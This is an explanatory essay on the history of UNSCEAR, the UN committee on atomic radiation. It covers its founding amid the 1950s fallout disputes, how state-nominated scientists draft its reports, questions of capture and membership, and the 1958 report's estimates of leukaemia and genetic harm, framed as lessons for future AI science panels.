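# UNSCEAR: how a Cold War committee assessed radiation, and what its design offers AI panels

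## Radiation, fallout and the founding of the committee

The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR, or "the committee") is a body of government-appointed scientists that reports to the UN General Assembly on how much ionizing radiation people receive and how it affects them. The Assembly founded it on 3 December 1955, during a dispute over nuclear tests, with fifteen member states. It now has 31, and a small secretariat in Vienna. It sets no dose limits and enforces nothing. Its founding members included the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, whose bombs had caused the dispute. Its design therefore interests people now building scientific panels on artificial intelligence, where rival powers again hold much of the evidence and have reason to doubt each other's account of the danger.

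### Doses and the harm they do

Ionizing radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that unstable nuclei emit as they decay. The damage that matters most in the body is to DNA. A cell may repair this damage, die, or survive with a mutation.

The gray is the unit of absorbed dose, equal to one joule of energy per kilogram of tissue. Four grays to the whole body at once is so little energy that it would warm a person by only about a thousandth of a degree, but it would kill about half the people who received it without medical care.

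A joule of one kind of radiation can do more damage than a joule of another, and some organs are more sensitive than others. Specialists therefore use a second quantity, effective dose, which they measure in sieverts:

effective dose = Σ (organ weight × radiation factor × absorbed dose)

The sum covers every organ and every type of radiation. The radiation factor is 1 for X-rays and gamma rays and 20 for alpha particles, and the organ weights add up to one. The thyroid's weight is 0.04, so 10 milligrays of gamma rays to the thyroid alone count as 0.4 millisieverts. A chest X-ray gives a patient at most about 0.1 millisieverts, and a CT scan of the abdomen around 10. Natural background radiation from space, rocks, radon gas in the air and radioactive potassium in the body averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide.

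The diplomats of 1955 instead used roentgens, which measure the ionization that X-rays cause in air. One roentgen deposits slightly less than 0.01 gray in soft tissue. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 777th Meeting* (1955), Sir Percy Spender of Australia listed what a person absorbs in thirty years: about 1.5 roentgens from cosmic rays at sea level, zero to 3 from soil and rock, about 1 from potassium, and perhaps 0.5 from medical X-rays in a country with good health services. The natural sources total 0.8 to 1.8 millisieverts a year in modern units, which is lower than today's average mainly because Spender left out radon. He thought reactors and weapons had so far added only slightly to the total.

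Radiation harms people in two ways. A dose above roughly one gray to the whole body in a short time kills so many cells that the person falls ill within hours or days, first with nausea and later with infection and bleeding as the bone marrow fails. This immediate tissue damage has a threshold, above which a larger dose causes worse illness. Radiation can also cause cancer, which is a stochastic effect, meaning that the dose changes the probability of the disease but not its severity. The cancer appears years later and looks like any other, so a doctor cannot tell from the tumour what caused it.

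Radiation can cause somatic harm, which affects the person who received the dose, or genetic harm, which affects that person's descendants through a mutation in an egg or sperm cell. The geneticist H. J. Muller had shown in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations, and in 1955 the genetic danger caused at least as much concern as cancer. V. K. Krishna Menon, speaking for India, told the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 780th Meeting* (1955) that mutations had no threshold, so any dose, however slight, could induce them. Spender warned that a hundred years might pass before anyone could assess the genetic effects of artificial radiation.

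Regulators had been slow to give up the idea of a safe dose. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes how the first experts took from industrial hygiene the assumption that exposures below some threshold do no harm, and based their standard on the reddening of white skin. In 1936 the US National Bureau of Standards published a "tolerance dose" for workers of 0.1 roentgen a day, which over a working year comes to about a hundred times natural background radiation. Ten years later American standard-setters began to write "permissible dose" instead, implicitly admitting that they could not certify any level as safe. In 1955 Poland's delegate told the UN General Assembly that research in his country put the tolerable level at 0.01 roentgen a day, a tenth of the 1936 figure.

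### Why fallout alarmed people far from the tests

A nuclear explosion produces hundreds of radioactive isotopes. The heavier debris falls within hours, downwind of the test site. A hydrogen bomb also throws fine debris into the stratosphere, where it spreads around the globe and returns to the ground over months and years. The average dose from this worldwide fallout was low, but it reached people in countries that had no nuclear weapons, had no say in the tests and often lacked the instruments to measure it.

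Strontium-90, one of the two isotopes that caused most of the worry, has a half-life of about 29 years, and the body treats it much as it treats calcium. A delegate explained to the UN General Assembly in 1957 that it settles on the soil, plants absorb it, and it enters the human body with food. It then lodges in bone and irradiates the skeleton and marrow for years. Children take up the most because they are still building bone. Doctors already knew the danger of bone-seeking isotopes from the young women who painted watch dials in the interwar years with radium, another chemical relative of calcium. The women pointed their brushes with their lips, and many suffered decay of the jaw and later fatal bone cancer. Lindee and colleagues note that their illness showed that radioactive material could be more dangerous when swallowed or inhaled than when it stayed outside the body.

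Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it matters mainly in the first weeks after an explosion. It too can reach children through milk, when cows graze on contaminated grass. The thyroid collects iodine, and because a child's thyroid is small, the same intake deposits more energy per kilogram of tissue than in an adult. Thyroid cancer may follow years later.

### From Bikini to the General Assembly

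On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It yielded fifteen megatons, though its designers had expected about six. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (Lucky Dragon No. 5), which was outside the danger zone the United States had announced. All twenty-three of its crew developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, but American officials said the cause was hepatitis.

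The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, tried to calm the public. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the fallout from Bravo was "far below the levels which could be harmful in any way". According to Lindee and colleagues, such exaggerations led scientists, including some who had worked closely with the commission, to challenge its authority, and the commission attributed their dissent to emotionalism.

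Pressure for an international response came from both governments and scientists. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on tests in April 1954. Poland's delegate told the UN General Assembly in November 1955 that the Asian and African governments that met at Bandung had asked for an end to tests, and that Bertrand Russell and a group of scientists had issued an appeal, as had eighteen Nobel laureates on 15 July 1955. Parliaments in London, Rome and New Delhi had debated the matter. Sweden was among the first governments to suggest an international study. Some states had also begun their own studies. The *Critique of British Medical Research Council* records that Britain's prime minister directed the Medical Research Council on 29 March 1955 to review the evidence.

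The United States asked the Assembly to take up the subject of fallout and proposed the committee, although it had the most to lose from an inquiry. At the UN General Assembly's *550th Plenary Meeting* (1955), the American delegate, James Wadsworth, gave the reason that the world had to understand the hazards of radioactivity to enjoy the full advantages of the peaceful atom, which President Eisenhower had been promoting since 1953. The American memorandum to the Assembly suggests a second reason. It said that properly safeguarded tests posed no threat to health, an assurance that Menon read back to the UN General Assembly with some scepticism. If Washington believed this, it could expect a scientific study to confirm it, and even a study with worse findings would not commit anyone to stop testing. Poland's delegate said that the Americans wanted to reassure the public. No American speaker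 admitted to this motive, but it fits the positions the delegation took in the following weeks.

### The bargain of November 1955

The First Committee, the Assembly's forum for political and security questions, took up a draft resolution sponsored by Australia, Canada, Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955). The sponsors proposed a committee of eleven states, each sending one scientist.

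The Soviet Union wanted the resolution to deal with the bombs themselves. Its delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, argued before the UN General Assembly that test explosions were the chief source of the danger and that the Assembly should take a position on the public demand to end them. He also asked for committee seats for Romania and for the People's Republic of China, which was not represented at the UN because the government on Taiwan then held China's seat. He wanted the committee to study protection from radiation and the treatment of radiation sickness. The sponsors replied that weapons were a matter for the Disarmament Commission and that the World Health Organization and the International Labour Office already dealt with protection. The final text included none of the Soviet demands.

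India's aims overlapped with these, but Menon pursued them differently. India's own amendments did not propose a halt to tests, although he supported an amendment on the subject from Indonesia and Syria. He pressed hardest to widen the range of evidence. Under the draft, the committee would receive information only from states that belonged to the UN or its specialized agencies. Menon pointed out that fallout did not stop at the borders of member states, and that measuring radiation, like tracking the weather or an epidemic, required data from everywhere. The American and British delegations answered that the change would reopen political decisions about who belonged to the UN, an indirect reference to China. Menon lost in the First Committee and tried again in the full Assembly. There the members rejected his amendment on the sources of data by 28 votes to 21, with 8 abstentions, so a switch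 of four votes would have carried it. They rejected its companion, on the distribution of documents, by 30 to 22, with 7 abstentions.

He also failed to win acceptance for India's proposal that the committee collectively evaluate the reports it received, a defeat that mattered a good deal later. Sir Pierson Dixon of the United Kingdom objected that even the geneticists of a single country could hardly agree, and said the first task was to gather the facts.

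The sponsors gave way on membership. The eleven states they had proposed were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, France, India, Japan, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Menon called the list unbalanced and warned against an oligarchy in atomic energy. He suggested that countries outside the nuclear contest might be the best judges of the facts, and asked for Egypt and Mexico to be added. Latin American delegations objected that the draft gave four seats to what Ecuador's delegate called the Anglo-Saxon countries and only one to their region. Twenty Latin American delegations proposed adding Argentina, Belgium, Egypt and Mexico. The United States and Britain resisted, arguing that a larger body would be unwieldy and that scientific competence should count for more than geography. But the twenty delegations made up a third of the Assembly's sixty members,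 and the amendment passed.

The committee began with fifteen members: Argentina, Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Czechoslovakia, Egypt, France, India, Japan, Mexico, Sweden, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Japan did not yet belong to the UN, and the sponsors insisted on a separate paragraph to invite it. The Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia held only two of the fifteen seats, but India, Egypt and Sweden stood outside both alliances, so the Western allies did not have the committee to themselves.

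The delegates were also clear that they were appointing states. Brazil's delegate saw this as an advantage because a country could put all its scientific resources behind its representative, while a lone expert could offer only his own. The question came up again after a budget committee agreed that the UN should pay the scientists' travel and subsistence, estimated at $43,000. Wadsworth protested in the UN General Assembly that such payments would make the scientists look like advisers to the Secretary-General or experts serving in a personal capacity. He said the committee would be "a governmental body", although its members were scientists.

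The First Committee adopted the amended draft, *Effects of atomic radiation* (1955), on 7 November, and the UN General Assembly passed it without a vote as resolution 913 (X) on 3 December. Kuznetsov again listed its defects but said the Soviet Union would support it because it would help international co-operation on the subject. Each side could accept the result. The United States had its study, with no mention of stopping tests. India had Egypt and Mexico on the committee and had removed the words "if appropriate" from the duty to report every year. The Soviet Union had a seat on a body that would have to publish something about fallout, and it remained free to demand a test ban elsewhere.

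### The mandate

The tasks stand in the second paragraph of the resolution, under six letters:

- (a) to receive and assemble information that member states furnish, both on levels of radiation and radioactivity in the environment and on scientific work about the effects of radiation "upon man and his environment";
- (b) to recommend uniform procedures for collecting samples, for instruments and for counting radiation;
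- (c) to compile the reports on levels into an integrated whole;
- (d) to review the national reports on effects, and to evaluate how useful each one is for the committee's purposes;
- (e) to report on progress every year and, by 1 July 1958 at the latest, to produce a summary of levels and effects, with those evaluations and with suggestions for further research;
- (f) to send documents and evaluations to the Secretary-General for publication and for distribution to member states.

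The mandate's verbs are modest. The only standards it mentions are standards of measurement, in clause (b), which were needed to compare a reading from Tokyo with one from Stockholm. Clause (d) covers the usefulness of individual reports, which is much less than the collective judgement India had asked for. Read narrowly, the mandate would have made the committee a clearing house. The text left its members to decide whether to state conclusions of their own.

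No clause gives the committee power to set dose limits, advise on protection or make recommendations about tests. These omissions were deliberate, since delegates had proposed including protection and testing and the majority had kept both out. In 2006, the UN Information Service's *United Nations Scientific Body still Tracks Radiation 50 Years on* still described a mandate limited to levels and effects, with protection and the benefits of radiation technology left to other bodies. These include the International Commission on Radiological Protection, a non-governmental group that recommends dose limits, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was still under negotiation in 1955.

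The committee also received no instruments of its own. Carlos Romulo of the Philippines had suggested that the UN run a radiation monitoring service, with posts wherever national networks left gaps, but he made no formal proposal, in the interest of harmony. He also suggested that the testing powers might invite the committee to watch their explosions, on a reciprocal basis. The resolution includes neither idea. Instead, it calls on "all concerned" to co-operate in making their data available, so a government could keep its measurements secret without breaking any rule.

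### One hazard from bombs, reactors and hospitals

A technology is dual-use when the same knowledge or material has both civilian and military uses. Atomic energy is the standard example, and in 1955 its dual use raised the awkward question of whether the committee should study only fallout or all radiation.

Dixon wanted a single inquiry into radiation from fallout and from peaceful atomic energy. He told the UN General Assembly that he saw no justification for distinguishing between them when their effects on human beings were the same, and that mutations from peaceful atomic energy deserved as much concern as mutations from fallout. Kuznetsov rejected the comparison. He said the two were as unlike "as a hurricane and a fan" and that radiation from peaceful uses was easy to control.

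Dixon was right about the biology. A given dose of gamma rays does the same damage to a cell whether it comes from a hospital's radium or from bomb debris, and a committee that looked at only one source could not have said what share of the total it made up. The British medical review had already considered peacetime exposures and weapons together. But Kuznetsov also had a point, though not a biological one. A patient benefits from an X-ray and the operator can switch the machine off, whereas nobody could switch off fallout, and most of the people who breathed and ate it got no benefit. Although the broad scope was better science, it also suited the governments that were testing weapons, because fallout looked small beside larger and more familiar sources. Lindee and colleagues report that officials of the Atomic Energy Commission routinely cited natural radiation to make fallout seem normal.

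In *From unscare to UNSCEAR*, Herran (2013) reports that the networks that tracked radioactivity around the world began in the late 1940s as military surveillance, and that governments used diplomatic strategies and intelligence techniques to control the debate inside the committee. From fallout collected for a health study, a rival could also learn something about the bomb that produced it, so each power had reason to be careful about what it shared.

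The Assembly chose the broad scope. Its resolution covers "ionizing radiation" from any source and mentions fallout only as one part of the subject. The committee held its first session in New York from 14 to 23 March 1956 and soon looked beyond fallout. In a statement to doctors, *The Responsibilities of the Medical Profession in the Use of X-rays*, it said that one of its most urgent tasks was to collect information on how much radiation people were receiving, including from their own physicians.

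## Scientists nominated by their governments

In Resolution 913 (X), the General Assembly named fifteen states and asked each government to designate one scientist as its representative, with alternates and consultants as needed. In this state-nominated delegation, the seat belongs to the state, and the government decides who fills it and can send someone else the next year. The members must be scientists, unlike those of an ordinary diplomatic committee, but the resolution contains no guidance on what a scientist should do when the evidence conflicts with the government's interest.

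Governments have described the committee as a governmental body or a group of scientists, depending on which suited them, and both descriptions were true. James Wadsworth, the American delegate, insisted in 1955 that it was a governmental body. Two years later, when Czechoslovakia complained that the UN was not doing enough about fallout, he answered that the committee consisted of "eminent scientists from fifteen countries" (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 894th Meeting*, 1957). The UN's internal auditors still hedge in OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), where they write that the committee consists of "scientists" or "representatives" of 31 states, with both words in quotation marks.

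International bodies commonly use experts in two other ways. In the first, experts serve in a personal capacity. A government may propose or even appoint them, but they do not speak for any government or take instructions from one. The International Commission on Radiological Protection works this way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the second. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, the panel's scientific leadership selects from the nominees, and the authors write the report as independent scientists. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), experts from observer organizations also review drafts in their own name, rather than on behalf of the organizations that put them forward. Government officials then meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

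Governments influence UNSCEAR by choosing its scientists, whereas they influence the IPCC mainly at the end, over the wording of its reports. The scientists who agree on UNSCEAR's conclusions already represent their governments, so no foreign ministry official reviews the conclusions afterwards.

### How a report is made

The committee's latest review of radiation and cancer took eight years from proposal to approval. At the 2017 session the American delegation proposed updating a 2006 review, and the other members agreed. Russia's delegates publish an account of each session, and their account of the 69th, *Итоги 69-й сессии Научного комитета по действию атомной радиации (НКДАР) ООН* (Аклеев, Азизова and colleagues, 2022), describes the next steps. The members approved a plan in 2018 and revised it a year later. A group of experts went through several thousand papers published since 2006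 and by July 2020 had selected 561, judging them by the people studied, their exposure, the comparison group and the outcome. Before the May 2022 session, fourteen countries sent 459 comments on the group's work, 386 of them editorial.

In April 2025, two months before that year's session, the delegations received a new draft. This time the group got 1,008 comments from experts in eighteen countries and two international organizations. It accepted 965 as editorial changes and kept 43 for discussion, according to Аклеев, Азизова and colleagues (2025), in *Итоги 72-й сессии Научного комитета по действию атомной радиации (НКДАР) ООН*. It considered none of them critical, and the committee approved the text. Most of the scrutiny therefore happens in writing before the session in Vienna, but delegates also examine reports in person. At the same meeting, they debated a report on heart and circulatory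 disease at length and checked the primary data behind it before approving it subject to revision.

The secretariat organizes this work and hires consultants. It used to do more of the drafting. UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (1977) describes groups of specialists from the delegations discussing working papers that the secretariat had prepared, with help from consultants appointed by the Secretary-General. The committee thanked them but took full responsibility for the result. Today groups of outside experts write most of the drafts. The group for a recent review of public exposure had 57 members from twenty countries, including four "critical reviewers", as well as observers from bodies such as the IAEA and the World Health Organization. The committee also brings in scientists from countries without a seat, recently Austria, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

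Some of the people who draft UNSCEAR's reports also belong to the delegations that approve them. Appendices to UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (2024) list nine scientific staff and consultants, and five of those names also appear among the American or German delegates. One is Helen Grogan. Her consultancy, RAC, describes her in *Helen Grogan attends 69th session of UNSCEAR* as a member of the American delegation and a lead writer of the public exposure review. Some overlap is hard to avoid because the pool of specialists is small, but it means a delegation may be reviewing its own member's chapter.

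The committee normally adopts a text by consensus, once no delegation objects. Any delegation can therefore delay adoption by objecting to a single sentence, so authors have a reason to prefer wording that nobody will refuse. Consensus broke down in 1958 over paragraph 54 of the final chapter, which dealt with nuclear tests. The majority adopted one version, and the committee printed the Soviet delegation's draft in a footnote.

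After the session the committee sends the General Assembly a short report with its conclusions and publishes the long scientific annexes separately, a practice that began in 1972. In 1977 the committee reminded the Assembly that it had separated the two only for convenience and that the annexes mattered most. The Assembly debates the report and passes a resolution on the committee's work but does not edit the science.

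### Who the delegates are

Governments looked for people who knew about radiation, many of whom worked for atomic energy agencies in the 1950s. The first American representative, the pathologist Shields Warren, had run the biology and medicine division of the Atomic Energy Commission. Sweden sent Rolf Sievert, the physicist after whom the unit of effective dose is now named.

In 1962 the chairman of a congressional hearing, Chet Holifield, asked for the delegates' names and their standing as scientists. *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout* includes the answer for four countries early in the alphabet, which had chosen very differently. All three Argentine delegates worked for the National Commission of Atomic Energy. Australia had picked the director of its government X-ray and radium laboratory and a professor of zoology from Tasmania. Brazil's four delegates were academics, including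 a Jesuit who directed a university institute of physics. Belgium's list began with a professor from a laboratory in the Netherlands, so a government could choose a scientist who worked abroad.

Some delegates still have ties to the nuclear sector. Russia's delegation in 2022 included two employees of Rosatom, the state corporation that builds reactors and makes nuclear weapons. Several others came from institutes of the Federal Medical-Biological Agency, which looks after the health of nuclear workers. None of the seven Russians at the 2025 session came from Rosatom, but four came from the medical agency's institutes. The group photograph also shows a diplomat from Russia's mission in Vienna. Other countries' delegates often come from radiation protection authorities or national laboratories. Sarah Baatout, who chaired the 2024 and 2025 sessions, works at the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre.

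Delegations also differ greatly in size. Over the six sessions up to 2024, South Korea sent 28 people, China 24, Russia 16, the United States eight, Pakistan two and Ukraine one. The UN will pay for one representative per member state, so a country that wants to comment on every chapter has to find and pay for the other specialists itself.

### Why rivals might believe them

The first argument for nomination is that a government will often trust its own scientist when it would not trust a foreigner. In 1955 neither Moscow nor Washington would have accepted the other's account of fallout. A representative can see the evidence, question it, and tell the government in private whether it is sound. The American reaction to UNSCEAR's first full report fits this argument. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 1011th Meeting* (1958), the American delegate, Barco, pointed out that UNSCEAR's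 table of doses very closely matched figures that the US National Academy of Sciences had published two years earlier. He evidently saw the match with American figures as a point in the report's favor.

But trusted scientists help only if they can agree, so the argument also depends on their sharing methods. Physicists largely did share methods, partly because the United States had spread its own. It gave other countries standard samples of strontium-90 to check their measurements against, and by the end of 1958 it had helped to set up 94 monitoring facilities in fourteen countries and had analysed some 25,000 samples. About a fifth of the papers the committee received were American. Genetics was harder because the committee had to estimate how many mutations fallout would cause, while official Soviet biology still favoured Trofim Lysenko, who denied that genes control heredity.

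The last step in the argument is that a government finds it awkward to disown a text its own representative has accepted. The debate of December 1958 gives this some support. Valerian Zorin, for the Soviet Union, cited the finding that even the smallest dose causes genetic damage, despite Lysenko's rejection of mainstream genetics. He said the committee's results implied that testing at the current rate could cause 3,750,000 cases of leukaemia, bone cancer and serious genetic damage within a generation, and he wanted the tests stopped. Barco, for the United States, emphasized the "wide margins of uncertainty" and the report's usefulness to doctors and engineers. Neither attacked the report, and both governments supported the resolution that kept the committee going. The Soviet and American signatures had given both sides a common set of numbers, which each could still interpret in its own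 way.

Even then, nominating a scientist did not satisfy every member government. Czechoslovakia had a scientist on the committee, but in 1957 its delegate asked for a world conference to "complete the work" with views from scientists everywhere. A government that expects to be outnumbered on a committee may also want a larger audience.

### Harmony, and what it cost

Sievert told the Assembly in the same 1958 debate that harmony had prevailed in the committee, "due no doubt to the strictly scientific nature of the discussions". He played down the split over paragraph 54, saying it was a disagreement about the terms of reference and did not affect the scientific parts. Barco also spoke of "scientific harmony".

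Historians have been less impressed. Herran found that governments worked to control the committee's debates. Soraya Boudia, a historian of radiation regulation, has argued that political leaders used international expertise of this kind to restore public trust, and that the committee served to put off more radical answers such as a test ban. Sievert was praising a body on which he sat, but he and the historians may both be right. Scientists can get on well when their governments have already decided what they may discuss. Sievert's own remark about paragraph 54 suggests this happened here, because the quarrel began where the science touched on stopping the tests.

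It is hard to know how much governments direct their scientists, because instructions are usually confidential. In 1958, the US government told its delegates what position to take on the disputed paragraph. Such instructions seem less likely for the many technical chapters that no minister reads, and a government that has chosen a scientist it can rely on may not need to give any.

Critics also suspect that nuclear establishments have captured the committee. The usual defence of nomination is weakest against this charge, because having American and Soviet scientists check each other should largely cancel out national bias but not a bias they share. Delegates whose employers all run or regulate reactors could agree across every political divide and still underrate the same danger. Their governments do have hopes for what the committee's work will achieve. In an October 2019 debate, India's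 delegate said that it would help to dispel "unfounded fears" behind public opposition to nuclear energy (UN General Assembly, *Summary record of the 13th meeting*, 2020).

The record also contains evidence against capture. The review approved in 2025 added ovarian cancer to the cancers with sufficient evidence of a link to radiation, and nine others to those with limited evidence. The committee also found stronger evidence of a link at doses below 0.1 gray for some cancers. A body bent on reassurance would be unlikely to reach these findings, and the Russian delegates, most of them from institutions close to the nuclear industry, reported them with approval. Scientists' employers also don't determine their opinions. Some of the scientists who challenged the Atomic Energy Commission over fallout had worked closely with it, and in 2013 Belgian delegates protested against the committee's draft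 on Fukushima. Letting governments choose the delegates does create a risk of capture, but the list of employers is not proof that it happened.

The people who received the largest doses have had less of a voice. When the committee wrote its first report, the United States administered the Marshall Islands, so the government that had contaminated the atolls also represented the islanders at the UN. It was Zorin, not a disinterested advocate, who told the Assembly that the islanders drank contaminated rainwater because they had no other supply. In June 1958, when Algeria was under French rule and France had a seat on the committee, the Egyptian scientist A. Halawani warned the committee that French tests in the Sahara would endanger Africa because sandstorms would spread the fallout.

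The committee's design tends to leave out exposed people, because delegations represent states and exposed people often live in a colony, a remote province or a small country that has no seat. The committee's 2024 report includes new dose estimates for test sites in the Marshall Islands, French Polynesia and Kazakhstan. Neither the Marshall Islands nor Kazakhstan is a member, and French Polynesia can take part only through France. The estimates may still be right, but a survivor or a local doctor might know what people ate after a test, for example, and has no regular way to tell the committee.

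### From fifteen members to thirty-one

The General Assembly decides which states belong, and it has enlarged the committee four times.

| Year | New members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Fifteen founding states | 15 |
| 1973 | Federal Republic of Germany, Indonesia, Peru, Poland, Sudan | 20 |
| 1986 | China | 21 |
| 2011 | Belarus, Finland, Pakistan, Republic of Korea, Spain, Ukraine | 27 |
| 2021 | Algeria, Iran, Norway, United Arab Emirates | 31 |

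In 1973 the Assembly left the choice of new members to its president, in consultation with the chairmen of the UN's regional groups, and each of the five groups gained one seat. The new members included West Germany, which had joined the UN only that September, and Peru, which was protesting against French atmospheric nuclear tests across the Pacific, which continued until 1974. Geography had thus become the accepted basis for sharing out seats, although the Americans and British had resisted it in 1955.

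China joined the committee in 1986, 31 years after the Soviet Union had demanded its inclusion. Its absence had mattered for the science. In 1958, India's delegate regretted that the committee had received no information from "a large part of the world". The Beijing government took over China's UN seat in 1971 but continued to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980, and it announced an end to such tests in 1986. With China's entry, all five recognized nuclear-weapon states were members.

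Belarus and Ukraine joined UNSCEAR only in 2011, 25 years after the Chernobyl accident, although both had been UN members since 1945. During the accident and its aftermath, the Soviet delegation had represented the contaminated areas of both republics. Of the six states that joined in 2011, five already ran nuclear power stations and Belarus was planning its first. For such governments, a seat also confers status. In *United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation*, the Belarus Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls membership a recognition of the country's science and evidence that others see it as a reliable user of nuclear technology, and mentions the new power station alongside these claims.

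By 2019 the Assembly had agreed on a procedure for future enlargements, and four states were attending as observers. In 2021 Algeria finally joined France on the committee, and Iran became a member while other governments were disputing the purpose of its nuclear programme. A larger committee has more expertise to draw on, but not every member sends scientists to every session. Mexico and Sudan sent nobody in 2019. About 180 scientists from 30 member states attended the 2024 session (UN Information Service, 2024), and 120 from 29 attended in June 2025. Sudan, which was in civil war, and Iran, which Israel had begun bombing three days before the session opened, were absent in 2025.

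### Russia and Ukraine at the same table

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and all 31 members took part when the committee met that May. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, China and Egypt joined by video, and Аклеев and colleagues attribute the mixed format to the pandemic. Russia, Ukraine, Poland, the United States and several other members made statements at the opening. The delegates then discussed second cancers after radiotherapy, cancer epidemiology and public exposure, as planned before the war.

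The committee has continued its work since. In 2024 it approved a review that covers current doses around Chernobyl in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine together, and uses the Ukrainian spelling, Chornobyl. Russian and Ukrainian delegates both attended the June 2025 session. Аклеев and colleagues, who give the Russian side's view, describe the atmosphere there as creative and friendly, though a Ukrainian delegate might have described it differently. They also note with satisfaction how many Russian studies the new cancer review uses, most of them based on long-term observation of exposed groups in Russia. Other countries would find these data hard to replace, which gives them a practical reason to keep Russia involved.

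Russia and Ukraine do not take part on equal terms. Russia has a larger delegation and had four scientists on the committee's two ad hoc working groups between 2019 and 2024, while Ukraine had none. Neither country supplied any of the officers elected in 2022 or 2024. The committee's task has also been easier because the work programme it set out in 2024 included no study of the war's dangers to Ukrainian nuclear plants. A disputed release of radioactivity from one of those plants would strain consensus far more than a review of radiotherapy. The war has not stopped the committee from meeting. The committee postponed the session planned for May 2026, but OIOS attributes that to staff shortages in the secretariat, where half of the eight posts were vacant.

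## The 1958 report and the road to the Partial Test Ban Treaty

According to the United Nations, the committee delivered its first full report on 13 June 1958 and the Secretary-General distributed it on 10 August. The timing was awkward for the United States. In March the Soviet Union had finished a series of nuclear tests and announced that it would hold no more if the other powers also stopped. A month later the United States began a large series in the Pacific.

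Documents from the time suggest that UNSCEAR's reports of 1958 and 1962 helped to settle the facts about fallout but had little influence on when governments stopped testing. UNSCEAR now goes further and describes the reports as the scientific grounds on which governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. This is the largest political effect anyone has claimed for its work.

### What the committee found

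Fallout had added little to the average person's dose. The committee calculated that the weapons exploded so far would give the ovaries or testes 0.1 millisieverts over thirty years, roughly the time from a person's conception to parenthood. Bone marrow would receive more, mainly from strontium-90. Over a seventy-year life, its dose would be 1.6 millisieverts in people who got most of their calcium from milk and 9.6 in those who got it from rice. The Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, a group of government lawyers, reprinted extracts containing these figures in its *Report of the Sixth Session* (1964).

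The committee's experts put natural radiation at about 1 millisievert a year, which would give 30 millisieverts over 30 years and 70 over 70 years. Fallout therefore added about 0.3 per cent to the dose relevant to heredity, but 14 per cent to the marrow dose of people who lived on rice. The rice figure came from Japan, where much of the soil is low in calcium and crops take up more strontium. Both marrow figures may have been too high, because the committee assumed that rain would not wash strontium out of the soil.

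The averages left out the people nearest the explosions. The committee said it generally could not calculate doses from early local fallout, and mentioned the Marshall Islanders and the Japanese fishing crew as known cases of high exposure. Its estimate of the dose to American thyroids from iodine-131, about 0.05 millisieverts a year in 1955 and 1956, excluded the areas next to test sites.

The committee concluded that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm, and perhaps harm to the exposed person. It reasoned that mutations increase in direct proportion to dose and that the body does not repair them once they are established. It admitted that this rested on theory and on experiments at fairly high doses. It also said that its estimates might be too low, which called for caution, or might exaggerate the danger of long exposure to low levels.

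### Counting cases with and without a threshold

The most contentious numbers were the estimates of how many people the tests would harm. The UN secretariat and a group of the committee's experts set out a method in a working paper, *An Approach to a General Method of Computing Doses and Effects* (United Nations, 1958). They finished it just before the committee's last session in June. The committee did not have time to accept the paper, but released it because it thought other scientists would find it useful.

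Fallout takes years to come down and then stays in soil, food and bone for decades, so each test commits people to doses they have not yet received. The group therefore worked out the dose that one year of testing would eventually deliver, and called this the dose commitment. It assumed that a tenth of the material in the stratosphere fell each year. At the average pace of testing from 1954 to 1958, one year of tests would eventually give the average person a dose of 0.053 millisieverts to the ovaries or testes. The marrow would receive about 0.12 millisieverts on a milk diet and 0.73 on a rice diet.

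For genetic harm they assumed no threshold and used this formula:

genetic cases = 3/7 × (share of births affected ÷ doubling dose) × dose × population

The share of births affected by spontaneous mutations was between 1 and 4 per cent. The doubling dose is the dose per generation that would produce as many new mutations as arise naturally, and the group put it between 100 and 1,000 millisieverts. The fraction 3/7 comes from a simplified population in which everyone has children at 30 and dies at 70. Only a dose received before having children can affect those children, so only the three-sevenths of the population under 30 count. For a future world population of five billion, one year of tests would eventually cause between 1,140 and 45,600 serious genetic effects. The high figure is forty times the low one because it is based on four times the share of affected births and a tenth of the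 doubling dose.

The group had evidence from people for leukaemia, though at much higher doses. The British medical review, for example, reported 91 proven cases among survivors in Hiroshima and Nagasaki between 1947 and 1954, where doctors would have expected about 25. Based on such data, the group assumed that a marrow dose of 10 millisieverts would cause 1.5 extra cases a year per million people for fifteen years, a total of about 23 per million. They multiplied this risk by the dose and by a population of three billion.

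| Source of radiation | Eventual leukaemia cases | Eventual serious genetic effects |
|---|---|---|
| One year of natural radiation | 6,800 | 21,500 to 860,000 |
| One year of tests at the 1954–58 pace | 820 if everyone lived on milk, 4,920 if on rice | 1,140 to 45,600 |

If leukaemia has a threshold dose, the risk depends on whether a person's total dose from all sources passes it, so multiplying an average dose by a population gives the wrong answer. Strontium collects unevenly, so some marrow may receive ten times the mean dose. If tests continued indefinitely at the 1954–58 pace, the mean lifetime dose on a rice diet would reach about 68 millisieverts, and the most exposed marrow could receive nearly 700. The group could say only that a threshold, if there was one, lay between zero and 4,000 millisieverts. If it were 4,000, worldwide fallout would cause no leukaemia. But a threshold below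 about 70 would protect nobody who lived to old age, because natural radiation alone would take them past it.

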